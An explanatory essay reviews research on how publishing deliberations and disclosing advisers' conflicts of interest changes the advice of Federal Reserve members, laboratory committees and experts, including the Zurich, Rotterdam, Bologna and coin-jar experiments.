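Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members were right. They collected 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and classed each one as favouring a higher or a lower interest rate. In their model, the right recommendation is the higher rate in a boom and the lower rate in a recession. The model also assumes that members have imperfect evidence about which one the economy is in, may lean towards higher or lower rates regardless of that evidence, and want outsiders to think they are unbiased experts.

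They estimate that members gave the right recommendation more often under publication than they would have under secrecy, when booms and recessions are weighted by how likely each was at the time. Publication helps by making members hide their biases. A president who usually favours high rates knows that a real expert would recommend a cut in a recession, so he is more willing to recommend one if outsiders can read what he says. The improvement has little to do with effort, because the model assumes that members read the economy equally well under both rules.

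Prat's model leaves this out, because his agent has no preference about the decision itself. An adviser who imitates an expert may ignore good evidence, as Prat's doctor does, but he may also give up a prejudice. The advice improves if the prejudice did more harm than ignoring the evidence does.

The benefit of publishing the transcripts depends on which mistakes matter most. Publication improved the estimated recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms, so someone who feared inflation much more than unemployment might prefer secrecy.

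Another problem is that nobody can directly observe whether a given month called for a higher rate. Iaryczower and colleagues instead infer it from the staff's forecasts and the pattern of members' own recommendations. If publication led members to make the same mistake, their agreement could count in the model as evidence that they had read the economy correctly. The model tests whether members' recommendations fit a consistent account of the economy, but not whether different recommendations would have led to lower inflation or fewer lost jobs.

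Iaryczower and colleagues also found that publication made Reserve Bank presidents respond more to economic conditions in their own districts. Under secrecy, regional unemployment had no clear effect on how often a president disagreed with the chair. Under publication, the estimated chance that a typical president disagreed fell from 29 per cent to zero as unemployment in his region rose from three points below the national average to a little over three points above it. Presidents tend to want higher rates than the chair, and high regional unemployment made them more willing to accept lower ones. In the model, larger differences between regions lead to more mistakes under publication but have no effect under secrecy. A president who expects people in his district to read the transcripts may give advice that suits them, even though the committee sets one interest rate for the whole country.

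*How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) describes the results of a 2015 study by Cannon that compares members' words with what the economy did later. Before 1993, the tone of the presidents' remarks predicted the state of the economy well in advance, while the governors' tone mostly matched current conditions. After 1993, the presidents' tone kept its predictive value, but the governors became more optimistic when the economy was weaker and less optimistic when it was stronger.

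Calomiris and Mamaysky conclude that governors were trying to make their remarks less meaningful. But bland remarks should have no relation to the economy, so blandness would not explain why the relation reversed. Turnover among the governors or changes in the economy could have contributed. The tone of a remark is also quite different from a recommendation about interest rates.

### Governors who stopped voting no

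The most striking change was that governors almost stopped dissenting in formal votes after 1993. *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) compiles every dissenting vote from 1936 to 2013, and Calomiris and Mamaysky use this record to compare governors with presidents. From 1957 to 2013 governors cast 208 dissenting votes and presidents 241, but presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards.

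| | Dissents per year, 1957–1993 | Dissents per year, 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The Fed had been publishing members' votes long before 1993, so publishing the transcripts exposed the arguments behind the votes, not the votes themselves. A governor who argued against Greenspan and then voted with him would now look inconsistent in the transcript. He could avoid this by voting against Greenspan or by keeping quiet in the discussion. Publication could therefore have increased dissenting votes as easily as reduced them, although the timing suggests that it silenced the governors.

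The rule applied equally to presidents, who went on dissenting, so any explanation based on the transcripts has to account for why governors reacted so much more. Iaryczower and colleagues offer an explanation based on their estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical president does. They also found that disagreement with the chair during discussions fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents.

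Another explanation, which Calomiris and Mamaysky believe, is that governors settle embarrassing disputes outside the meeting. This is easier for governors than for presidents, because governors work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described how Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If publication moved more of the argument into these visits, the transcripts would show less disagreement even though governors were as frank as before. But the visits may also have reduced dissent for reasons unrelated to publication.

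The chair's power is a third possible explanation for the fall in dissent. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically passed almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. A governor may see little point in voting against someone who nearly always wins. This explains why dissent is rare, but it explains a fall in dissent after 1993 only if the chair became more powerful around then. Hansen and colleagues mention that Greenspan may have become more powerful, especially among the governors.

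The economy also affects dissent. Thornton and Wheelock found that dissents rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high. Comparing the calm years after 1993 with a period that includes that turmoil therefore overstates the effect of the change in disclosure. But they found no link between dissent and inflation or unemployment at other times, so a calm economy probably can't explain why the governors almost never dissented for twenty years.

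More recent votes also count against a simple link between publishing transcripts and less dissent. In July 2025 two governors dissented at the same meeting, although they knew that the Fed would publish the transcript five years later.

### Publishing the speeches but not the debate

Hansen and colleagues suggest that central banks publish the prepared part of a meeting and keep the open debate private. They cite the Bank of England, whose committee members debated freely on the first day of each meeting and read out prepared explanations of their views on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, and none of the first.

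This arrangement protects the kind of discussion that became stiffer at the Fed. The Fed's experience is weaker evidence that publishing prepared speeches makes members work harder, since newcomers may have begun citing more figures before 1993. The arrangement also limits what the public learns. A member who changes his mind on the first day can present only his final view on the second, and readers will not find out who persuaded him.

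Calomiris and Mamaysky doubt that more transcripts would make the Fed accountable. They want the Fed to announce how it will respond to economic data, so that Congress can check its decisions against a stated strategy. Outsiders could then judge the committee's actions without reading its debates, but they would still not know which members had given good advice.

Kevin Warsh, whose 2014 review preceded the Bank of England's reforms, became chair of the Fed in May 2026 and has reduced what it tells the public. Rugaber reported that the statement after Warsh's first meeting had 132 words, down from 341 in April. It gave no hints about future decisions. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, says he is also reducing how often the committee votes on interest rates. If it votes less often, members will have fewer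 chances to dissent formally, and a low count of dissents will be an even less reliable measure of how much they disagree.

These changes affect what markets learn immediately, which is separate from the transcripts. Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the Fed to publish the transcripts sooner, along with the staff's forecasts, to make it more accountable (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). A shorter delay would let the public judge members while more of them were still in office. It would also give members more reason to worry about how they sound, and if the discussions were recent enough to trade on, Greenspan's objection about the markets could apply again. Under the five-year rule, the public will not be able to read the committee's debates under Warsh until 2031 at the earliest.

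## Laboratory committees under three levels of secrecy

Researchers cannot tell from the Fed's transcripts how able each member was or which interest rate was right. In a laboratory, they can set each member's ability and the correct decision, then change only what outsiders see of the committee.

A committee has an advantage over a lone adviser because its members can pool their evidence. Suppose two doctors read the same scan, and one is much better at it. If they know which one, they can follow her reading and be right as often as she is. If neither will admit to being the weaker doctor, they lose much of that advantage. The clinic's director might see only the treatment they choose, or she might also see how each doctor voted or read their discussion before the vote.

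In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) compared these three arrangements in a model and then in an experiment with students.

### A model of two members who know their ability

In the model, two committee members choose between keeping the status quo, called blue, and changing it, called red. The change needs both votes, and the two options are equally likely to be right. Each member is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise. A strong member always sees the right colour, while a weak one sees it with probability σ, between a half and one.

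The members first hold a straw poll, in which each tells the other which colour he saw or stays silent. Each can then say whether he is strong or weak, and finally they vote. The principal always learns which option was right. As in Prat's model, members care only about how likely she thinks it is that they are able, but unlike Prat's doctor, they know their own ability.

Under secrecy, the principal sees only the decision, so she must think equally well of both members. They both want the decision to be right, and they tell each other everything. If one of them is strong, they follow him. They can go wrong only if both are weak, in which case they follow their evidence if it agrees and toss a coin if it does not. The chance of a mistake is the same whichever option is right:

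(1 − *q*)² · (1 − σ).

Weak pairs toss a coin when they disagree because they care about their reputation. If they always kept the status quo instead, a correct change would come mostly from committees with a strong member. It would then earn more credit than correctly keeping the status quo, so weak pairs would start choosing change.

Under full transparency, the principal sees the straw poll, the discussion and the votes. A weak member who admits his weakness gets a reputation of zero, so he says whatever a strong member would say, and nobody can learn anything from what members claim about their ability. Members still report their colours honestly, but each votes for the colour he saw, regardless of what the other member reported.

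The values used in the experiment, *q* = 0.25 and σ = 0.55, show why. A weak member has seen blue and hears that his colleague has seen red. The colleague might be strong, so his evidence is better on average, and the chance that red is right is 62 per cent. But a strong member is certain of his colour and never switches, so if the weak member switches to red, the principal will conclude that he is weak. If he sticks to blue, there is a 38 per cent chance that blue is right, in which case she will put the chance that he is strong at 38 per cent. His expected reputation is about 0.14 if he sticks and zero if he switches, so he votes for blue and blocks a change that he thinks is probably right.

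A transparent committee therefore changes the status quo only when both members have seen red. If the status quo is right, the chance of a mistake is

(1 − *q*)² · (1 − σ)²,

and if the change is right, it is

1 − [*q* + (1 − *q*) · σ]².

With the experiment's numbers, these come to 11 and 56 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in both cases under secrecy. The average rises from 25 to 34 per cent. All of that rise comes from committees where a strong member knows that the change is right and a weak colleague has seen blue. The weak member gives way under secrecy but not under full transparency. Two weak members who disagree are wrong half the time under either rule. Under full transparency each sticks to his colour and the status quo wins, which affects when they are wrong but not how often.

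Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole described a similar stubbornness in 1996. The managers in their model know how well they read evidence and want a reputation for learning quickly. A young manager overreacts to his own evidence to look able, since able managers have more reason to trust theirs. An older manager refuses to change an investment when new evidence goes against it, because changing it would suggest that he had misread the earlier evidence.

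Under the third arrangement, the principal sees the votes but not the discussion. Fehrler and Hughes predicted exactly as many mistakes as under secrecy, because members can admit weakness to each other in private, agree on the better option and then both vote for it.

### The experiment in Zurich

Fehrler and Hughes tested the model in May 2013 with 132 students in Zurich. In each of twenty rounds, the computer put the students into new groups of two voters and one observer, who played the principal. It then chose a blue jar, with eleven blue balls and nine red ones, or a red jar with the numbers reversed. A strong voter saw a ball of the jar's colour, and a weak voter saw a ball drawn from the jar at random. The voters reported a colour to each other, chatted online for up to 90 seconds and voted on the jar's colour.

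The observer then learned the jar's colour and the group's decision. Depending on the session, she also saw the votes, or the votes and all the messages. She entered the percentage chance that a voter was strong, and he earned two points for each percentage point. She could earn up to 100 points for an accurate rating but only one or three for a correct group decision, so voters had little reason to get the decision right for her sake.

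The table gives the percentage of committees that chose wrongly, with the model's predictions in brackets. The figures come from the October 2016 draft by Fehrler and Hughes. The appendix to the published article repeats the draft's results on how observers' ratings changed over the rounds.

| | Secrecy | Votes published | Everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo was right | 28.3 (25.3) | 15.5 (25.3) | 15.8 (11.4) |
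| Change was right | 25.8 (25.3) | 46.1 (25.3) | 50.7 (56.1) |
| All committees | 27.0 (25.3) | 30.8 (25.3) | 33.3 (33.8) |

Compared with secrecy, full transparency roughly doubled mistakes when the change was right and nearly halved them when the status quo was right. Both differences are statistically significant, so the experiment shows clearly that transparency made committees stick with the status quo more often. The evidence that it increased mistakes overall is much weaker, because the rise of 6.3 percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

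Better evidence that committees lost information comes from those in which a strong voter had seen red and a weak voter had seen blue. None of these committees made the wrong decision under secrecy, but 45 per cent did under full transparency, where the model predicted that all of them would.

The students did better than predicted partly because they were more honest than the model's voters. Under full transparency, half of them said in the chat whether they were strong or weak. Four-fifths of these claimed to be strong, and 49 per cent of those claims were true, although only 25 per cent of all voters were strong. When a partner with the other colour claimed to be strong, weak voters changed their minds 47 per cent of the time, whereas under secrecy they always did.

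Changing one's mind also lowered a voter's rating less than in the model. Observers gave voters who voted wrongly an average rating of 15 per cent, when it should have been close to zero because strong voters almost never voted wrongly. When a weak voter's partner claimed to be strong and had seen the other colour, switching reduced the weak voter's rating by only about four points on average, which is not significantly different from zero. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that some observers may have been reluctant to deprive other students of money. If so, voters might be less willing to switch in front of observers who don't mind giving low ratings.

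### Why publishing the votes did harm

When observers saw the votes but not the discussion, committees made almost the same pattern of mistakes as under full transparency. The model had predicted the pattern found under secrecy, because it assumed that strong members would tell their colleagues the truth. With votes published, strong members lied about their colour in 19 per cent of cases and stayed silent in another 5 per cent, whereas under secrecy they never did either.

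When individual votes were secret, a strong voter who misled his partner could cause a wrong decision and lower both their ratings. Observers rated voters 48 points lower after a wrong decision than after a right one. When observers could see individual votes, the group's decision made almost no difference to how they rated each voter. A strong voter could then mislead his partner and vote correctly himself with almost no effect on his own rating.

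Strong members as a group can gain from keeping quiet. If they share what they know, weak members also vote correctly, and a correct vote is then weaker evidence of ability. In the model, a member who votes correctly has a 33.5 per cent chance of being strong if everyone shares, and 37.7 per cent if everyone votes for his own colour. So there are other equilibria in which strong members share less, and strong members prefer these to the one Fehrler and Hughes used for their prediction.

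This does not fully explain the lies. No single voter could change what observers expected of voters in general, so he gained nothing by either lying or telling the truth in a particular round. Most strong voters told the truth anyway.

In the table, publishing votes looks nearly as harmful as publishing everything, partly because of committees that had little information to lose. When two weak voters disagreed, they kept the status quo about three-quarters of the time with votes published, compared with a little under 60 per cent under secrecy. This difference affected which cases they got wrong far more than how many. Among committees where the strong voter had seen red and the weak one blue, 23 per cent chose wrongly with votes published, about half the rate under full transparency. That figure excludes committees where both voters had seen red and the strong one lied, so the true loss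 was probably somewhat larger.

Publishing the votes also did little to help observers identify the strong voters:

| Average rating, per cent | Secrecy | Votes published | Everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong voters | 53.5 | 47.7 | 60.8 |
| Weak voters | 37.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Difference | 16.1 | 15.8 | 31.4 |

Full transparency doubled the difference, because weak voters often revealed their weakness in the discussion by admitting it, avoiding the subject or changing their minds. Full transparency therefore improved sorting, unlike complete conformity in Prat's model, even though it made members less willing to use each other's evidence. When observers saw only the votes, much of the same harm occurred without the better sorting.

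### When the principal would still prefer transparency

A hospital might worry much more about adopting a dangerous new treatment than about rejecting a good one. Full transparency suits such a hospital, even though it leads to more mistakes, because stubborn committee members rarely agree on a change.

In the model, she prefers full transparency to secrecy if a correct decision to keep the status quo is worth more to her than a correct change by a factor of at least

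1 + 2*q* / [(1 − *q*) · σ].

With the experiment's numbers, this factor is about 2.2. It rises with the share of strong members, because a committee with more of them has more information to lose. Calculated from the students' actual mistakes instead of the predicted ones, the factor is about 2.0 for full transparency and 1.6 for publishing the votes alone.

Fehrler and Hughes gave observers three points for a correct blue decision and one for a correct red one, so full transparency should have benefited them. Observers under full transparency earned more from group decisions than those under secrecy, but the difference was not significant.

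A cautious principal would do better still with a secret committee that always kept the status quo when two weak members disagreed. By the model's formulas, it would wrongly change the status quo 11 per cent of the time, the same as a transparent committee, and would miss 39 per cent of the changes it should make, compared with 56 per cent for a transparent committee. But the principal can't rely on members to follow this rule. She would put each member's chance of being strong at 41 per cent after a correct change, and at only 28 per cent after a correct decision to keep the status quo. Two weak members who disagreed would therefore be tempted to choose the change, and she could not tell that they had broken the rule.

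### Secret meetings before the public one

Otto Swank and Bauke Visser argued in 2013 that public pressure for transparency leads committees to hold their real discussion in a pre-meeting before the public one, which can undo the benefits of transparency. In a 2015 version of their paper, Fehrler and Hughes noted that a secret pre-meeting followed by a public vote has the same structure as their arrangement with published votes. Pre-meetings look better in their model than in Swank and Visser's, because members who meet in private can admit weakness and reach a better decision.

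The experiment gives little support for this optimism, since strong voters misled their partners in private. But the students had only 90 seconds with a partner they could not identify, and Fehrler and Hughes reshuffled the groups every round to stop students from returning favours. Members of a real committee may work together for years, and they can stop listening to a colleague who has misled them. A pre-meeting among them might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

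Members also need to trust that the pre-meeting will stay secret. *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020) studies advisers who can leak what they hear. These advisers represent groups with different interests and have no career concerns. For example, a trade agreement may bring large gains to one industry and smaller losses to another, and a representative of either industry can block it. If the losing industry's adviser learns who will lose, she can leak the information and stop the agreement. The other advisers therefore have reason to withhold that information, even in a closed meeting.

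Fehrler and Hahn predicted that a committee under threat of leaks would approve as few worthwhile projects as a formally transparent one. Their experiment largely confirmed this. Participants shared less information than when secrecy was secure, and the groups they represented were worse off. They still shared more than was in their own interest, which led to many leaks. Closing a meeting to the public may therefore achieve little if members expect someone to leak what was said.

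### Conformity and contrarian votes

Whether committee members who want to look able go along with others or oppose them depends largely on whether they know their own ability.

Suppose that only 20 per cent of patients with certain symptoms need an operation. A weak doctor, who reads scans correctly 60 per cent of the time, reads a scan as showing that the patient needs one. The chance that he is right is only 27 per cent, so he should prescribe tablets. A strong doctor with the same reading, who reads scans correctly 95 per cent of the time, would have an 83 per cent chance of being right and should recommend the operation. If doctors know their ability and vote honestly, a public vote for the operation therefore suggests that the doctor is strong. Doctors who want to look strong are then tempted to vote for it too often.

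*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models members who know their own ability but cannot talk before they vote. When their votes are public, they vote too often against the option that seemed likelier at the start. When only the decision is public, they go along with existing biases, including any bias in the voting rule. For example, if a reform needs a large majority, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Levy finds that transparent committees are more likely to accept reforms, but that secrecy with the right voting rule can lead to better decisions.

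Fehrler and Hughes found the opposite effect on reforms, with transparent committees less likely to change the status quo, but weak members behave similarly in both models. A weak member who only wanted to be right would rely on something other than his own evidence, but he avoids doing so because it would reveal his weakness. In Levy's model, he would rely on the belief everyone shared at the start, so he votes against that belief. Fehrler and Hughes made both options equally likely at the start, so there is no shared belief to oppose. Their weak member would rely on his colleague instead, so he refuses to be persuaded. When each member sticks to his own view and a change needs every vote, the status quo usually wins.

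Members who don't know their own ability have more reason to agree with each other. In a 2007 model by Visser and Swank, able members always receive the correct evidence, so any disagreement between two members proves that at least one of them is not able. Members therefore present a united front so that outsiders will think they agreed.

A member of such a committee also has less reason to be stubborn. Fehrler and Hughes point out that, if he doesn't know his own ability, his reputation is settled once he has told the others what he saw, so changing his vote afterwards reveals nothing more about him. In that case, full transparency does at least as well as secrecy, provided members speak at the same time. If they speak in turn, as in the model Meade and Stasavage tested on the Fed, a later speaker can protect his reputation by agreeing with an earlier one.

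### A test with members who do not know their ability

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the 2007 model with 282 participants in Rotterdam. Committees of two decided whether to accept a project that was equally likely to earn 110 points or lose 120. Each member had a two-thirds chance of being able. Able members received a correct signal about the project, and the others received a worthless one. Nobody knew who was able. The evaluators who rated the members saw the decision but never learned whether it was right.

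A committee that cares only about the project should accept it when both members have good news and reject it otherwise. Acceptance then shows that the members agreed, so the chance that each is able rises from 67 to 77 per cent. A rejection lowers that chance to 61 per cent, because the members may have disagreed. Members who care about their ratings are therefore tempted to accept the project even when their evidence conflicts. With the payments in the experiment, the model predicted that they would do so a third of the time.

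Evaluators gave higher ratings after an acceptance. But committees with conflicting evidence accepted the project too often, at about the same rate whether or not ratings affected their pay. Some participants may have liked the gamble, since those who described themselves as more willing to take risks were more likely to accept it. An outsider who saw these decisions could easily have mistakenly blamed concern for reputation.

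Reputation had a clearer effect on what members told outsiders. In some sessions, members stated how confident they were in the decision. When ratings affected their pay, 71 per cent of these statements were "very confident", compared with 28 per cent when ratings did not affect pay. The statements became less informative, but evaluators could still learn more about ability from them than from the decision alone. A principal who cannot observe results may therefore learn something from an adviser's stated confidence, even if the adviser has reason to exaggerate it.

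In private, members misreported their evidence to each other less than 1 per cent of the time, far less often than strong voters did in Zurich when votes were public. Members did not know their own ability, so they had no reason to set themselves apart from weaker colleagues. The evaluators also saw no individual votes, so members could not have gained by misleading each other. Either fact could explain the difference, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

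### Members with biases of their own

In the Zurich experiment, members had no stake in the decision itself. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) adds a personal bias towards one option and lets members abstain. In its model, competent members know the right answer, and incompetent members know they have no information about it.

An incompetent member can help by abstaining. If one of three members knows the answer and the other two vote at random, the committee is right three times in four. If those two abstain, it is always right. But when votes are public, abstaining reveals incompetence, so an incompetent member who cares about his reputation votes anyway. On the other hand, publishing votes gives a competent but biased member more reason to vote for the right option, because people will see if he votes for the wrong one.

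Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested this with 216 students in Bologna, grouped into committees of three. A correct group decision earned each member ten points. Each member's favoured option earned that member one extra point in some sessions and fourteen in others.

| Per cent | Secret votes | Public votes |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias: uninformed members who abstained | 50.4 | 21.6 |
| Small bias: correct decisions | 85.4 | 84.3 |
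| Small bias: correct decisions in the last five rounds | 88.9 | 76.9 |
| Large bias: informed members who voted correctly against their bias | 40.8 | 79.3 |
| Large bias: correct decisions | 66.5 | 77.8 |

Public voting clearly helped when biases were large. When biases were small, public voting made uninformed members vote when they should have abstained, but it significantly worsened decisions only in the last five rounds. The benefit under large biases agrees with the estimates of Iaryczower and colleagues, who found that publishing the Fed's transcripts made members hide their biases.

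The students in Bologna, however, had no audience. Mattozzi and Nakaguma represented reputation with a fixed payment for a correct vote, nine points under public voting and one under secret voting. The experiment shows how people respond to a larger reward for being right individually, but not whether real observers would provide that reward. The generous ratings in Zurich suggest that real observers might not punish mistakes as much.

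The effect of secrecy also depends on what stays secret. In the main model of Mattozzi and Nakaguma, outsiders can still see how many votes each option received when voting is secret. If they see only the decision, a member's reputation depends on whether the committee as a whole is right. In that case, an incompetent member who cares more about reputation is more willing to abstain. A committee that publishes an anonymous vote count may therefore make worse decisions than one that publishes only the result.

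Some of these problems may be worse in larger committees than in committees of two or three. In a larger committee, one vote rarely changes the decision, so a member gives up less by voting to protect his reputation. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* makes a similar argument about any personal reward attached to a vote. In the model by Mattozzi and Nakaguma, incompetent members of very large committees no longer all abstain, even if outsiders see only the vote count.

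The experiments also gave members their evidence without requiring any effort, so they could not measure how transparency affects effort. In the model of *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), members have to work for their evidence, and they work harder and make more correct decisions under transparency. Renes and Visser describe a related 2021 experiment by Fehrler and Moritz Janas, which compared experts who advise a principal separately with experts who decide as a group. The separate advisers gathered more evidence, but the groups were better at combining their evidence.

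## Experts who must declare their interests

In the Bologna study, the experimenters assigned the students' biases and varied only the visibility of their votes. Many real rules instead make advisers disclose their interests, such as a doctor's consulting fees, an analyst's shares or a scientist's sponsor. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe disclosure as the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest. Disclosure is easy to agree on because the adviser keeps his fees and the client, knowing about them, can discount his advice.

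Disclosure works only if the client judges how far the fees have shifted the advice and corrects for it, and the adviser does not respond by giving worse advice.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can fail on both counts. Cain describes their experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University in his dissertation of the same title. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between \$10 and \$30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The six jars held \$18.16 on average. The experimenters shuffled the advisers' reports every round so that an adviser could not build a reputation with one estimator.

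Estimators earned up to \$5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers earned money on the same scale. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to \$5.50. Half of the conflicted advisers had their pay scheme disclosed to the estimator in large bold type. Advisers also privately recorded their own best estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate, so the experimenters could measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

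| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Exaggeration | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who read the note departed from the advice by about \$2.50 more than those who had no note, but the advice itself had risen by \$4. Their errors were significantly larger, and they earned about a fifth less, although the difference in earnings is only borderline significant.

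Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount his suggestion may raise it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The coin jars were not an ideal test, because nearly everyone underestimates their value. Inflated advice pushed guesses towards the truth, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, and an undisclosed conflict did not make estimators less accurate. The extra errors after disclosure came from guesses that were too high for some jars or from some people, and too low for others. Cain corrected for the underestimation by measuring errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars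 were worth. By that measure, the average error was \$3.41 with no conflict, \$4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and \$6.20 with a disclosed one.

Disclosure also made the exaggeration less predictable. Its standard deviation was \$6.35, compared with \$4.10 without disclosure, so an adviser might easily have added less than a dollar or more than \$13. An estimator who knew that every adviser added \$7 could have subtracted it, but with this much variation, estimators who read the note knew only which way to correct the suggestion, not by how much.

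People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, and gave them a suggested answer for each that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

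### House prices, reputations and real experts

Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment that avoided the problem with the jars. They asked 261 people to estimate, or advise on, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about \$190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the adviser had to write out the disclosure by hand.

Advisers without a conflict suggested about \$204,000. Conflicted advisers suggested \$236,137 if the estimator did not know about the conflict and \$255,394 if he did. This time, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment, so the discounting did not make up for the worse advice.

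Four rounds with the same partner give an adviser only a weak reason to protect his reputation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) studied a laboratory market in which principals could use advisers' reputations to choose between them, and found little self-serving advice before disclosure was introduced. Disclosure brought biased advice back, in a form that principals found hard to detect. Reputation had apparently been keeping the advisers honest, and disclosure weakened that effect.

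Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker doubt that the good results would carry over to medicine, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has come to believe in his sponsor's drug is not lying, so his patient has no obvious falsehood to discount. Cain and Banker have a stake in this debate because Cain ran the original experiments, but their objection is easy to test by comparing deliberate with sincere bias.

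A patient who distrusts the advice may still follow it. Cain suggests that once both people know what the adviser stands to gain, the client can feel obliged to help him get it. In later experiments, people felt this pressure even when disclosure had reduced their trust. Patients could avoid it by getting a second opinion, but they rarely do, partly because they don't want to insult the first doctor.

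Most evidence from real advisers concerns the effects of conflicts of interest, not of disclosing them. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Danielle Li studied the scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favoured projects in their own area but were also better at judging them, and their knowledge tended to matter more than their bias. Ignoring every reviewer with a declared interest would therefore remove good advice along with the bias.

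The research has also concentrated on money. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* notes that researchers knew little about disclosing other biases, such as a doctor's preference for the treatment he specialises in. This is a large gap, because a hospital can forbid its surgeons to take fees from a manufacturer but cannot remove the preference for surgery that comes with their specialty. Robertson likewise writes in *Biased Advice* that the relative merits of disclosure, bans and other remedies are poorly understood.

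### Why an adviser may say more if his bias is secret

Disclosure can harm even a perfectly rational client, who would avoid the mistakes made by the students who read the notes. *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Madarasz and Li, 2008) compares a rule that forces an expert to reveal his bias with one that leaves it secret, and finds many cases where both the expert and the client do better with secrecy.

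Suppose the right dose of a drug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams. The doctor knows the right dose but cannot prove it, and he can say only "low" or "high". His private interest is equally likely to be in the patient taking 30 milligrams too much or 30 too little.

If the patient knows that her adviser wants her to take too much, she will interpret "low" to mean that she needs almost nothing. Even when the right dose is zero, he wants her to take 30. Saying "low" would lead her to take nothing, and saying "high" would lead her to take about 50, which is closer to 30. He therefore says "high" whatever the right dose is, so she learns nothing from him and takes 50.

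If she doesn't know which way he leans, "low" might come from a doctor who is exaggerating downwards, so she takes 34 milligrams after hearing it instead of almost nothing. A doctor who wants her to take too much finds that acceptable, and says "low" whenever the right dose is below 20. A doctor with the opposite interest says it whenever the right dose is below 80. After "high", she takes 66. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 29 milligrams to 24, and the doctor is better off too.

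Ming Li proved more generally, in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, that revealing an expert's bias never benefits the expert or the client if the expert knows the truth exactly and the client does not know which way the expert leans. The second condition would probably not hold for a doctor with fees from a drug company. He is unlikely to want his patients to take less of its drug, so they would already guess which way he leans.

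### Evidence that an expert can withhold

An expert with test results can show them to the client, so she doesn't have to take his word for them. But he can still withhold results he dislikes. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) examines how a client interprets an expert's silence. If he shows her no results and she knows a drug's maker pays him, she suspects he is hiding bad ones and avoids the drug. But he may have no results, and her suspicion then leads her to a worse choice than she would have made without knowing about the payments. The paper finds that disclosure harms the client when the expert's bias is small.

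*The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts* (Bourjade and Jullien, 2011) considers a biased expert who also wants people to think him able. Able experts find evidence more often, so an expert who presents none looks less able. This gives him a reason to reveal even results that go against his interest. Making his interest public can weaken that reason.

Suppose that half of all experts are able and find evidence 80 per cent of the time, while the rest find it 40 per cent of the time. An expert who produces evidence has a 67 per cent chance of being able. If nobody hides evidence, an expert who produces none has only a 25 per cent chance of being able, so staying silent lowers his reputation by 42 percentage points.

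Suppose that half of the experts have a strong interest and hide half of what they find. If outsiders cannot tell which experts these are, silence lowers every expert's reputation by 30 points. Publishing interests reduces that loss to 24 points for the experts with the strongest reason to hide evidence, because outsiders realise that their silence may have nothing to do with their ability. It raises the loss to 42 points for the others.

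Bourjade and Jullien find the same pattern when experts can choose how much to hide. Publishing experts' interests can make a moderately biased expert reveal everything but a strongly biased one reveal less. Whether the principal gains depends on how many experts of each kind there are. She could also exclude the most biased experts, as the American drug regulator does for its advisory committees. The remaining experts would then lose more by staying silent, but she would give up whatever the excluded experts knew, which Danielle Li's results suggest could be considerable.

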